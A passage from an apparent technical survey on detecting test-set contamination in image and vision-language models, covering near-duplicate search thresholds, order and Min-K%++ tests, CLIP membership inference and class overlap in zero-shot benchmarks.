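The totals could instead be too high, for two reasons. Some of the near copies show the same person or object in a different pose, so they may be separate photographs from one session. The false-positive rate measured on Flickr30k also doesn't carry over to LAION-400M. It was zero at a threshold of 0.98 and at most 0.0000002 at 0.95, but this is evidently a rate per pair of images, and LAION-400M is about 13,000 times larger than Flickr30k. At the same rate, every test image would have about 85 false matches in LAION-400M, yet most had no match at all. The exact-copy rates are safer lower bounds, and the totals would need to be checked by eye.

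Ramos and colleagues cite earlier estimates that vary widely. OpenCLIP's developers used pHash to search LAION-400M and estimated its overlap with various test sets at 1% to 5%. OpenAI's search for CLIP found up to 21.5%. A search of an Instagram collection found less than 1% overlap with four validation sets, including CUB. Because the detectors and collections differ, these figures don't show which collection is cleaner.

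### When most flagged images are not copies

A loose threshold can produce far more false matches than real ones. Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions*, trained a CLIP-style model on 26.9 million captioned web images and then searched those images for 25,417 test images from six benchmarks. They used the detector that won the 2021 contest and took their threshold, 0.604169, from *DataComp*. The search returned 1,195 candidate pairs. They checked these and confirmed copies of 15 test images, or 0.06%. Removing those images changed the average retrieval scores by at most 0.02 points.

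*DataComp* reports that the same detector, at the same threshold, had 90% precision and found 80% of the copies on the contest's data. Precision was much lower on the benchmark images largely because copies are rarer there. In the contest's validation data, 10,000 of the 50,000 queries had a copy to find, so the detector would find 8,000 copies and make about 890 false matches, or one for every 45 queries without a copy. At that rate, 25,400 clean benchmark images would yield about 565 false matches alongside 12 of the 15 real copies, a precision of about 2%. The actual result, 15 images from 1,195 pairs, is close to this rough estimate.

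*DataComp* used the detector to clean a pool of web images and flagged about 2.8% of the pool as near-duplicates of test images. Many of those were probably not copies. These false matches matter little for cleaning, because each one removes only one web image, but they mean that 2.8% could be far too high as an estimate of overlap.

A high match rate can still be accurate. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), which covers Vietnamese image captions, reports that SSCD matched 401 of a benchmark's 558 test images to another dataset's training images. The same search found no matches for a second benchmark, so the detector wasn't flagging everything.

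A medical scan flagged as a match can be far from a copy. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) searched 1.85 million figures from medical papers for the images in SLAKE, a set of questions about scans. They used two versions of SigLIP, a CLIP-style model. The smaller version flagged 19.8% of the SLAKE images and the larger one 4.2%.

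The two versions had flagged 20 distinct images between them, and Xu and colleagues inspected each one beside its match. In 19 pairs, the scans showed the same part of the body from the same angle, but the anatomy, side markers and dates showed that they came from different patients. The other pair was ambiguous. Xu and colleagues concluded that SLAKE's images come from sources like those of the published figures, and that the search hadn't shown copying. The percentages are also less precise than they look, because they correspond to 19 and 4 images out of about 96, which gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 13–29% and 2–10%.

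Xu and colleagues took 5,000 of the published figures, measured how close each was to its nearest neighbour among the rest, and set the threshold so that only the closest 1% would pass. This threshold was less strict for chest X-rays than it seemed, because the medical literature mixes many kinds of figure, and two chest X-rays naturally resemble each other more than most of those figures resemble their neighbours.

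The control tests support this explanation. None of 2,000 paintings or 2,000 everyday photographs passed the threshold. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions whose images come from elsewhere, the larger model flagged 0.89% of images, about the intended rate, but the smaller one flagged 4.88%. The paintings and photographs were too different from scans to reveal this problem.

### Thresholds for camera-trap frames, specimens and scans

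A similarity score that indicates a copy among holiday photographs may be common between different images made to a standard format. Xu and colleagues' thresholds correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.982 and 0.985, slightly above the level that Ramos and colleagues used for exact copies. Even so, pairs of scans from different patients exceeded them. The encoders differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a threshold chosen for one kind of image is clearly unsafe to use on another.

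The remedy is to calibrate the similarity threshold on pairs of images that are of the same kind but cannot be copies of each other. These could be camera-trap frames of one species from different cameras, herbarium sheets of one species with different catalogue numbers, or scans showing the same view of different patients. The searcher measures the similarity of each pair and sets the threshold above nearly all of the scores.

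The calibration pool also has to be large. If each unrelated pair has a probability $p$ of passing the threshold, and the collection holds $N$ images, the chance that a clean test image gets at least one false match is about

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

if the pairs are independent. With $p$ at one in 100 million and 52 million museum and camera-trap images, this is about 41%. A threshold that made no mistakes in a million trial pairs could therefore still flag a large part of a clean test set.

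A second trial measures the miss rate. The searcher resizes, recompresses and crops some images from the collection, uses the altered versions as queries, and counts how many fail to return the original. The alterations should be ones that people really make, for the same reason that complicates the 16% figure above.

Dark and overexposed camera-trap frames contain so little information that many of them have nearly the same hash. When a program groups matching images, one false match can join two groups, and a chain of false matches can join hundreds of unrelated pictures. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of British wildlife, therefore accepts a hash match only if the images' DINOv2 embeddings also have a similarity of at least 0.80. A similarity of 0.92 or more counts as a match even without a hash match.

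The searcher also has to decide what counts as a copy. A camera trap takes a burst of 3 to more than 10 frames each time something moves, according to *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026). Frames from one burst are near copies, but a frame of a different animal in front of the same tree is not, although its embedding may be just as close. Where the collection has kept sequence numbers and timestamps, they are a better way to tell these cases apart than any image comparison.

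Gu and colleagues note that one museum record can include several views of a specimen, other specimens from the same jar, and pictures of the label alone. A search for overlap should count a second view of a tested specimen as a near copy, but not a different plant on a similar sheet. Pictures of herbarium sheets often include the label, so an inspector can compare labels to tell these cases apart. Running an embedding search and then comparing the candidates' labels would be a practical way to settle the open question about BioCLIP 2 and Herbarium 19.

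Matching images by hash or thumbnail alone can be misleading, as two studies of brain scans show. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* began with a deliberately loose screen that kept 33,432 of 4.69 million pairs. At full resolution, no pair from different patients reached a correlation of 0.95, and no two images were identical. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) examined another collection, where matching by hash alone chained 1,500 images into a single group. A check of the actual pixels still found near copies in the training data for 569 of the 1,600 test images (35.6%).

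### Inspecting pairs and reporting the rate

When there are only a few hundred candidates, it is best to inspect them all. For larger searches, the searcher can divide the test images into bands by the similarity of their best match, inspect a random sample from each band, and weight the results. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes this method for a newspaper's search of 2.7 million document pages. The program's threshold had a precision of only 28% but caught 86% of the duplicates, which suited reporters who wanted to find as many as possible.

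If band $b$ contains $N_b$ test images, and an inspector finds $c_b$ copies among $n_b$ of them, the estimated number of test images with a copy is

$$\hat{C}=\sum_b N_b\,\frac{c_b}{n_b}.$$

Here is how it might look for CUB's 5,794 test images, with invented numbers:

| Similarity of best match | Test images | Inspected | Copies found | Estimated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 60 | 60 | 54 | 54 |
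| 0.85 to 0.95 | 240 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 20 |
| Below 0.75 | 4,494 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

An estimated 134 images, or 2.3% of the test set, are copies, with a standard error of about 18 from the two middle bands. A threshold of 0.85 would flag 300 images, of which about 114 would be copies. This is a precision of 38%, and it would catch about 85% of the estimated copies.

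In the bottom row, finding no copies among 100 images is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3%, or about 135 of the 4,494 images. The lowest band could therefore contain as many undetected copies as the whole search found. Inspecting more images there narrows the range slowly, so the trial with altered copies is usually a better guide to what the search missed. An inspector who sees only the best match can also overlook a copy ranked second or third. *MONET* retrieves 64 neighbours for each image.

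If nobody has inspected the weaker candidate matches, the report should give the confirmed overlaps as a minimum and say how many candidates remain unjudged. *Only Means Only* (2026) does this for a benchmark of edited photographs. It reports a minimum of four confirmed overlaps among 2,917 test photographs, or 0.14%. It leaves the 78 candidates returned at a looser hash distance unjudged and declines to call the test set clean.

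The measured overlap rate also depends on how much of the collection the search covered. George Washington University's search for CUB photographs relied on species names in captions, so it would miss a copy captioned only with an automatic file name. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, searched YFCC100M as a stand-in for CLIP's unreleased data. CLIP trained on only part of YFCC100M, so a match there doesn't prove that CLIP trained on the image. CLIP also trained on much other data, which could include test images that the search didn't find.

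*ReuScope* (2026), an audit of a medical video benchmark, recommends reporting how the images were prepared, the rule for flagging a pair, how matches were selected, what the search covered, and how similar unrelated images of the same type are to each other. Another team can use these details to repeat the search or judge whether the threshold was suitable.

For each confirmed copy, the searcher should also save the text that came with it in the collection, because a test image may appear there with a different caption. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026), a study of captions rated by people, found that almost half of one test set's samples used an image that was also in a particular training set, but only one sample had the same image and caption. For CUB, the searcher should check whether the copy's caption names the species.

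## Testing for exposure when the pretraining data are hidden

When a pretraining collection is closed, as CLIP's is, outsiders can only query the finished model and look for behaviour that training on the test would cause. They also have to rule out other causes, which is harder, because a model can do well on a question that wasn't in its training data.

The choice of test depends on what the developers let outsiders obtain from the model:

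| Test | Access needed | Possible sign of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Recall from a cue | Written answers | The model supplies details that it could not have worked out |
| Changed question or picture | Written answers | Accuracy falls after a change that should not matter |
| Order of the examples | Probabilities of given texts | The published order is unusually probable |
| Token scores for one example | Probabilities of all possible next tokens | Even the least expected words are fairly probable |
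| Image-text similarity | Embeddings | An image and its caption match unusually well |

The first four tests apply only to models that produce text, including vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. CLIP produces embeddings, so only the last test applies to it. If the developers release the weights, testers can run any test that suits the model and also examine its internal activity.

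### The order test

Benchmark builders usually publish their questions in a file with a fixed order. If they shuffled the questions first, a language model that never saw the file has no reason to find that order more probable than any other. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

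1. Join the examples in their published order and add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. Do the same for $m$ random orders.
3. Count the random orders that score higher than the published one.

The p-value is

$$\hat{p}=\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\{\log p_\theta(\mathrm{seq}(X))<\log p_\theta(\mathrm{seq}(X_{\pi_i}))\}}{m+1}$$

where $\theta$ is the model, $\mathrm{seq}(X)$ is the benchmark in its published order, $X_{\pi_i}$ is the $i$-th shuffled version, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. If 2 of 99 shuffles score higher, the p-value is 3/100, or 0.03. It can never fall below $1/(m+1)$, so very small values require a great many shuffles.

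Oren and colleagues therefore also give a version that needs less computation. They cut the file into about 50 runs of consecutive examples and shuffle only within each run. For each run, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the published order, then use a t-test to check whether the mean difference is greater than zero.

To see how much exposure the test can detect, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and planted ten test sets in the data. The version of the test that needs less compute missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values of 0.16 to 0.48. It detected all seven that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below 1 in 10 billion. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

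The test assumes that the published order is arbitrary, which is often untrue. If a file groups several questions about one scan, seeing the first may help a model predict the next, even if the model never trained on the file. Oren and colleagues checked for this with control models that could not have trained on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. The controls included BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical text from PubMed, and GPT-2, which was released before MMLU. The test flagged at least one of these controls on 14 of MMLU's 57 files, so Oren and colleagues dropped those files from the analysis.

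This approach can reveal a leaked question file but not a copied photograph, because a photographer's website doesn't show where a CUB picture appears in CUB's list.

### Scores for single questions

Min-K%++ gives each example its own score. For every token $x_t$, the tester computes

$$z_t=\frac{\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is everything before the token, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability under the model's own predictions for that position. The score is the average of the lowest K% of these values. A text from the training data should score high, because even its least expected words are fairly probable to the model.

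Xu and colleagues, whose image search produced mostly false matches for SLAKE, also tested whether vision-language models had seen the questions and answers. They set K at 20 and tested CheXagent, which was built for chest X-rays, and three general-purpose models, InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. Since scores from different models aren't directly comparable, they took each model's score on a question and subtracted the median score of the other three. They flagged a model on a benchmark if the difference exceeded 100 on more than 5% of the questions.

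They also listed each model's 25 highest-scoring questions and compared the lists. They reasoned that separately trained models would agree on which questions were unusually easy only if the models had all trained on those questions.

Both methods seemed to show exposure to SLAKE. CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision each had gaps above 100 on about 24% of the questions. Their top-25 lists were identical, though the expected overlap by chance was less than one question. An early draft of the paper attributed this to shared training data.

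Xu and colleagues then added BLIP-2, a general-purpose model from 2023 with no documented training on medical questions. It had gaps above 100 on 19.8% of SLAKE's questions, and its top 25 questions were the same. On VQA-RAD, where the other tests found nothing, it shared 21 of its top 25 with CheXagent. Xu and colleagues withdrew their first interpretation and advise against using either method without an outside control model.

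The explanation lies in the comparison group. InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL scored low throughout SLAKE and dragged the median down, so every other model looked suspicious. Xu and colleagues express a model's score on question $i$ as

$$s_{i,m}=g_m e_i+b_m+\delta_{i,m}+\text{noise}$$

where $e_i$ is how easy the question is, $g_m$ is how strongly model $m$'s scores respond to easiness, $b_m$ is a constant for that model, and $\delta_{i,m}$ is the effect of exposure. Subtracting the median leaves $(g_m-\tilde{g})e_i$, with $\tilde{g}$ the typical response of the comparison group. A model with a high $g_m$ therefore shows large gaps on easy questions even when $\delta$ is zero. In their simulation without any exposure, unexposed models exceeded the 100 mark on 30.7% of questions.

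The real figures fit this account. Adding BLIP-2 cut the largest gap from about 3,400 to 1,700, as expected when the median changes from a low score to the average of a low and a high one. The formula for $z_t$ may also explain how such gaps arise. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one token, and the reference answer uses another with probability $\varepsilon$, then $z_t$ is about $-1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or roughly −3,200 when $\varepsilon$ is one in 10 million. Two models that strongly favor a different word, or perhaps just a different capital letter, could therefore make all the others look exposed. Consistent with this, the large gaps occurred only on closed questions, such as those with yes-or-no answers.

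### The order test on medical questions

The order test doesn't compare a model with others, so this problem doesn't affect it. Xu and colleagues ran it with 10,000 shuffles on SLAKE, VQA-RAD, PathVQA (questions about pathology images) and a public copy of part of OmniMedVQA, a larger medical benchmark. For OmniMedVQA they added MedGemma, a model tuned on medical data. VQA-RAD produced no p-value below 0.116 for the four main models. The notable results were:

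| Benchmark | Model | p-value | Control models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0005 | BLIP-2 0.31, InstructBLIP 0.97 |
| PathVQA | LLaVA-OneVision | 0.002 | BLIP-2 0.0016, InstructBLIP 1.000 |
| OmniMedVQA | InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL, CheXagent | 0.0001 each | BLIP-2 1.000 |
| OmniMedVQA | LLaVA-OneVision | 0.0008 | BLIP-2 1.000 |
| OmniMedVQA | MedGemma | 0.0028 | BLIP-2 1.000 |

BLIP-2 reproduced the PathVQA result, so exposure probably doesn't explain it. Xu and colleagues attribute the result to the order of the questions in the released file, which appears to group them by source slide.

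The test separated all five medical and general models from BLIP-2 on OmniMedVQA. Xu and colleagues call this their strongest evidence of leakage and recommend treating the public copy as contaminated. The public copy contains only a training split, so developers who used it may not have broken any rules.

This conclusion seems too confident. When the order is arbitrary, a p-value that rounds to 1.000 is about as unusual as one below 0.0005. BLIP-2 scored the published order lower than almost every shuffle, which suggests that the order has some structure that affects even an unexposed model, here in the opposite direction. When Xu and colleagues sorted the questions by answer length, the change triggered the test for the other five models but not for BLIP-2. Since BLIP-2 didn't respond to this known cause, using it as a control can't do much to rule out others.

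It is also somewhat unclear what the test measured. Xu and colleagues say that anyone can recompute the p-values from one saved log-likelihood per question. The sum of those numbers is the same in any order, so the statistic must depend on order in a way the paper doesn't explain. If the model scored each question separately, the test can't show whether it memorized their order.

The SLAKE result for Qwen2.5-VL is more convincing, because both controls gave unremarkable values. Its p-value is 0.0135 after multiplying by 27, the number of tests in the study, which is a standard correction for running many tests. This makes exposure plausible for that one model. A control from the same model family, trained before SLAKE's release, would be a better check than BLIP-2.

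### Tests that need only written answers

Exposure is clearest when a model supplies facts it could not have worked out. *NumLeak*, a 2026 paper on public numerical data, asked nine models for past values given only a date. The best models' answers for the US stock market's monthly excess return correlated with the published figures at 0.92 to 0.99. A date alone doesn't reveal a month's return, so the models must have learned the figures or something derived from them. A forecasting test on those months would therefore partly measure memory.

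Most benchmark answers are easier to guess than that, so other tests change the question and look for a fall in accuracy. MM-Detect, from Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, makes two kinds of change. For multiple-choice questions, it shuffles the options so that the correct one moves. For captions, it translates the text into Chinese and back, then compares how well the model fills in missing words in the two versions. The main measure is

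$$\Delta=\text{accuracy after the change}-\text{accuracy before it}$$

and a clearly negative value is a sign of exposure. A second measure, $\Phi$, is the share of all questions that the model gets right before the change and wrong after it.

Song and colleagues checked the method by training versions of LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, with and without 1,340 test questions from ScienceQA. The clean version scored 61.4% before the answer options were shuffled and 61.5% after. A version given the questions late in training fell 3.3 points, from 70.2% to 66.9%, but still scored 5.4 points above the clean version. Exposure can therefore raise a score by much more than the size of $\Delta$.

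Song and colleagues then tested twelve models from 2024 and earlier. On the ScienceQA test questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by 2.4 points, and no other model's fell by more than 0.5. On the benchmark's training questions, Claude's score fell by 5.3 points. Song and colleagues call both kinds of drop contamination, but the drop on the test questions could be chance. By their figures, about 166 of Claude's test answers went from right to wrong and 134 from wrong to right. The difference of 32 is a little under two standard errors, which is weak evidence when there are twelve models and several benchmarks. The drop on the training questions is nearly five standard errors, too large for chance, though a tendency to favour certain answer positions could contribute. Their category of "minor" leakage begins at a fall of 0.2 points, or about three questions in 1,340.

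Song and colleagues also tested the language models inside some of these systems on MMStar, a benchmark whose questions require an image, without showing the image. LLaMA2-7B got 25.6% right, which they take as a sign that its text data included some of the questions. But guessing among four options would get about 25% right. The score is too close to chance to show much, even though the researchers told the models to say when they couldn't answer and a separate check suggested that this discouraged guessing.

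In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried several such tests on models they had deliberately trained on benchmark questions, and rated option shuffling as unreliable. Their alternative uses an image generator to redraw the scene so that a different option becomes correct, for example by changing the number on a speed-limit sign. People then discard pictures that don't clearly support the new answer. A model that has memorised the old answer should do worse on the new picture.

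On MMStar, the clean LLaVA model rose from 37.8% to 69.3% with the new pictures, which were evidently much easier. One contaminated version, trained for three passes over the benchmark, fell from 54.3% to 38.2%. The method also worked with pairs of real photographs of the same scene. Park and colleagues say that it doesn't need a clean model for comparison. But the evidence that the new pictures were no harder than the old ones came from the clean models' scores, so anyone who builds a new set should run the same check.

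Smaller exposures are much harder to detect. Park and colleagues mixed another benchmark, RealWorldQA, into a training set of 665,000 examples and trained a model on it for one pass. The model scored 51.8% on the original pictures and 50.0% on the new ones, a difference of eight pictures out of 440. The clean model scored 4.3 points higher on the new pictures than on the originals, so the two models behaved differently, but a tester without the clean model would have had little evidence of exposure.

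### Membership tests on CLIP-style models

A membership test estimates whether a particular example was in the training data. Researchers usually report its AUC, the probability that a random seen example scores higher than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

In *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models*, Ko, Jin and colleagues (2023) tried to detect which image-caption pairs CLIP models from the OpenCLIP project had been trained on. Their simplest test treats a high similarity between an image and its caption as a sign that the model saw the pair, because CLIP's training rewards that similarity. On models trained on LAION, its AUC was 0.75 to 0.79. A second test also measured how far the similarity fell when they cropped, rotated or otherwise altered the image, which helped slightly. For a third, they trained a classifier on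 the embeddings, using pairs known to be unseen and others that were probably seen, and reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94.

Average scores can make such a test look more useful than it is. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen pairs, the simplest test caught only 5% to 8% of seen pairs. If 116 of CUB's 5,794 test photographs (2%) were in the training data, the test would flag about 8 of them, along with about 57 photographs that were not in the training data.

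A more basic problem is that, in Ko and colleagues' evaluation of the LAION models, all the seen pairs came from LAION and all the unseen pairs from other datasets. A classifier could do well by recognising the dataset, without detecting any effect of training. The similarity test has a related weakness. LAION-400M's compilers kept only pairs that OpenAI's CLIP rated as similar, so many of those pairs would score high even on a CLIP model that was not trained on them.

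Ko and colleagues defend their design by arguing that a real investigator would also face images from different sources. They also wanted to test a model trained on all of LAION, which left no unseen LAION pairs for comparison. Models trained on only part of LAION performed much worse. These are good practical reasons for the design, but they don't show that the test detects exposure.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined eight datasets for evaluating membership tests and beat the best published result on each without querying a model. In one of them, LAION-MI, the seen captions come from LAION's English data and the unseen captions were translated from other languages. The translator never produced certain characters, so short strings of characters identified 8.9% of the seen examples at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared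 with 2.5% for the best test that used the model.

Dates can cause the same problem for images. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced VL-MIA, a benchmark that takes its unseen images from recent Flickr posts or an image generator. In the Flickr version, the seen images are COCO photographs from before 2014. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a small image classifier on 300 of these pictures, and it reached an AUC of 0.99 without access to any vision-language model. When they then ran membership tests on COCO and LAION images, one test separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.91, even though the models had trained on both.

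Zhu and colleagues randomly divided images from the same source into seen and unseen groups. Existing tests, including Min-K%++, distinguished the groups only slightly better than chance. Classifiers with access to the models' internal embeddings also separated them poorly, so having a model's weights isn't enough to detect exposure reliably.

Researchers have tried to repair the comparison by matching the two groups. *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (2026) did this for LAION-MI, testing an image generator. Matching lowered the AUC from CLIP similarity alone from 0.668 to 0.503. The AUC of the paper's own membership test fell from 0.611 to 0.571, so a weak signal remained, but it could reflect another difference between the groups that matching didn't remove.

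Das and colleagues recommend using models whose training data were a random sample of a larger pool, because the rest of the pool is then a fair unseen group. DataComp offers such pools along with CLIP models trained on them. If the developers filtered the training sample, testers must apply the same filter to the unseen group.

Zhu and colleagues also identify three situations in which membership tests can work: the model made several passes over a small dataset, the tester has the original text, or the tester judges a set of images together. CLIP's repeated passes over its data may help, but the captions for any CUB photographs in that data are unknown. A set-level test also needs unseen bird photographs with the same mix of dates, cameras and subjects. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (2025), which proposes set-level tests, acknowledges that they assume such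 a match.

Newer methods require less access, but testers still need a fair comparison. *DistractMIA* (2026) uses only written answers and chooses its settings with a small public reference set. *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (2026) queries CLIP-style models with text alone to find out whether they trained on a person's identity. A version for birds might show that the model had learned a species name, which is class overlap, but it wouldn't show whether a test photograph was in the pretraining data.

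### How to read a result

If a model reproduces specific details that it could not have inferred or found during the test, that shows exposure. A very low p-value from the order test is also strong evidence if the builders shuffled the file, the result survives correction for the number of tests, and suitable control models give ordinary p-values. Neither result shows that the model saw the images or how much exposure raised its score.

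A fall in accuracy after a change to the benchmark, a high Min-K%++ score, agreement between models or a high membership score only raises the suspicion that a model saw the benchmark in pretraining. The evidence is stronger if control models that could not have seen the benchmark don't show the same pattern. For a membership test, a classifier that never queries the model should also be unable to distinguish the seen and unseen groups.

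A test can come back negative because the exposure was too slight or of a kind it can't detect. Oren and colleagues' test missed test sets that appeared only once in the training data, and it can't detect questions that entered the data individually. A model that trained on questions with shuffled answer options can pass MM-Detect even if it saw every question. Testers should therefore plant known numbers of copies in a comparable model's training data and report the smallest exposure that their test detects. None of these tests has settled whether OpenAI's CLIP trained on the CUB photographs, so the lineage record still lists that exposure as "possible".

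## Checking whether the test species and labels were already taught

If a developer deletes every copy and near copy of CUB's test photographs from LAION-400M and trains a new CLIP-style model on the rest, the model still learns what an indigo bunting looks like and what people call it, because the remaining data includes other photographs of the species with captions that name it. These photographs aren't copies of anything in the test, so an image search won't reveal the class overlap, and the developer has to compare the test's class names with the captions instead.

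### Matching the names

The check has four steps:

1. Collect every name of each test class. For a species, these are its current scientific name, its older scientific names (synonyms) and its common names.
2. Reconcile these names and the pretraining labels against one reference list, so that synonyms and spelling variants count as the same class.
3. Search for the names in all the labels and captions on the lineage record, including those behind the starting weights.
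4. For each class, record the closest relative found (the species itself, another species in its genus, or another genus in its family) and the kind of name attached to it.

Common names are poor identifiers. Stevens and colleagues point out that one species can have several common names and that several species can share one. For example, the image catalogue *TreeOfLife 200M* includes a photograph of *Bombus pensylvanicus* under the common name "Bumble bee", which fits any bumblebee.

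Scientific names work better if the match uses the genus and species name together. *Rare species*, the data page for a test of 400 threatened animals, has only 385 different species names without the genus, so a script that matched on those alone would confuse some of the animals. Two unrelated organisms occasionally share the full two-part name, so it is safer to compare the kingdom or family as well.

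Reconciling names can change the result a great deal. Gu and colleagues wrote a program, TaxonoPy, that looks up each label in GBIF's reference taxonomy and then, if necessary, in two others. The raw data for BioCLIP 2 had 1.36 million distinct classifications. TaxonoPy removed about 30% of them (407,000), including synonyms and provisional names. It changed 98.7% of the records from the Encyclopedia of Life but only 0.3% of those from GBIF, whose taxonomy was the preferred reference. Many of the changes may have been minor, but matching raw text between the two sources would be risky.

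A label search can also miss species that appear in the training images. About 93% of the images in BIOSCAN-5M have no species label, so a model may have trained on photographs of a tested insect labeled only with its family. Other labels are wrong. Gu and colleagues found camera-trap records with up to 10,000 images under a single label, even when the images showed a duck, then a swan, then a goose. They kept only records with 15 images or fewer, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

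Captions are harder to search than labels. A caption containing "crane" may not be about the bird, and a photograph of a crane may have a caption that doesn't mention it. The searcher should therefore look at a sample of the matching images for each class before recording an overlap. It also helps to record the number of genuine matches, since a concept's frequency may affect accuracy. If the collection isn't public, the searcher can only infer overlap from the size and sources of the data.

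Step 4 is necessary because "seen" and "unseen" are too coarse. A model that has never trained on the Laysan albatross may have trained on two other albatrosses, or only on gulls. The two cases are very different tests of generalisation, but in a list of exact matches the species would count as unseen in both.

### ImageNet classes in the older zero-shot tests

Class overlap was distorting zero-shot results before CLIP. In the usual set-up, an image network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes computed an embedding of each picture, and a second model learned to connect the embeddings with descriptions of the classes. Researchers kept the test classes out of the second model's training data but, as Xian and colleagues pointed out in 2017, not out of the image network's.

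ImageNet's class list includes some of the test classes in four benchmarks. In aPY, a small set of objects and animals, 7 of the 12 test classes are also in ImageNet: monkey, wolf, zebra, mug, building, bag and carriage. In AWA1, a set of 50 kinds of animal, 6 of the 10 test classes are in ImageNet, including the giant panda and the hippopotamus. The scene benchmark SUN shares 6 of its 72 test classes with ImageNet, and CUB shares 1 of 50, the indigo bunting.

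Xian and colleagues then built new splits with the same number of test classes, none of them among ImageNet's 1,000. They called the old divisions the Standard Splits and the new ones the Proposed Splits. In an extended version of the paper, Xian and colleagues ran 13 methods on both. Averaging their results gives these accuracies, in percent:

| Benchmark | Test classes in ImageNet's 1,000 (old split) | Standard Split | Proposed Split |
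|---|---|---|---|
| AWA1 | 6 of 10 | 69.8 | 53.3 |
| aPY | 7 of 12 | 31.4 | 32.0 |
| SUN | 6 of 72 | 49.9 | 48.1 |
| CUB | 1 of 50 | 45.3 | 44.5 |

On AWA1, all 13 methods lost accuracy, by between 8.7 and 27.6 points. The ranking also changed, with SAE falling from first on the Standard Split (80.6%) to ninth on the Proposed Split (53.0%). Anyone choosing the top method from the old results would have picked one that depended unusually heavily on the overlap, or at least on the old choice of animals.

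The new split tests different classes, which may be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to ImageNet. On aPY, nine of the 13 methods scored higher on the new split, although more than half of the old test classes had overlapped with ImageNet. The new aPY test set is also larger, with 7,924 images compared with 2,644 in the old one. The average drop of 16.5 points on AWA1 therefore can't be taken as the amount by which overlap had raised scores.

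Xian and colleagues found some more direct evidence when they noticed that every method was more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the others. This is consistent with pretraining on those classes raising the scores, though a giant panda may simply be easier to recognise than most animals. They also traced a published score of 62.8% on SUN to a network trained on MIT Places, a collection of scenes that includes some of SUN's test classes. With an ImageNet-trained network, the same method scored 59.1% on the same test classes. Differences between test classes can't explain that gap, but training on scenes would probably help on SUN even without any shared classes.

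The Proposed Splits guarantee only that the test classes are not among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A model pretrained on ImageNet-22k or web captions needs a new check. The count of overlapping CUB classes is also narrow, since it includes the indigo bunting but leaves out partial matches such as the albatrosses.

### Kinetics classes in action recognition

Video researchers had the same problem for longer. In zero-shot tests of action recognition, a model has to name actions, such as archery, for which it had no training clips. By 2021 most of the models relied on networks trained on Kinetics-400, a dataset of videos showing 400 kinds of action. *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (Gowda, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues, 2021) found that Kinetics covered many of the classes in the three usual benchmarks: 70 of the 101 in UCF101, 29 of the 51 in HMDB51 and 13 of the 16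 in Olympics.

They looked for matches in two ways. First, they ran a Kinetics-trained network on every benchmark video and noted which Kinetics label it chose. Second, they used a text-embedding model to find the Kinetics label closest in meaning to each class name. They counted a class as overlapping in any of these cases:

- The two names were the same.
- One class contained the other, as "playing cricket" contains "cricket bowling".
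- Both searches led to the same Kinetics label, and a manual check confirmed the match.

The video search found pairs of classes that a list of names would have missed, such as "typing" and "using computer". Gowda and colleagues still had to use judgement. They kept "pizza tossing" as an unseen class, although Kinetics has "making pizza", because nobody tosses the dough in those videos.

The video search would also be useful for species. A tester could run a classifier trained on the pretraining labels over the test photographs. If it gave nearly all the pictures of one species the same unfamiliar label, that label could be a synonym missing from the reference list or the name of a lookalike species, so someone would have to check.

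Gowda and colleagues moved all the overlapping classes into the training split and tested on the remaining 31 classes in UCF101 and 22 in HMDB51. They dropped Olympics because only three classes remained. They compared this split, TruZe, with ten random splits of the same size. All six methods did worse on TruZe, by 1.1 to 6.8 points on UCF101 and 1.7 to 8.9 points on HMDB51. E2E, whose developers had removed overlapping classes from Kinetics before training, lost the least. On UCF101, it was half a point behind the leading method, CLASTER, on the random splits and 0.3 points ahead of it on TruZe.

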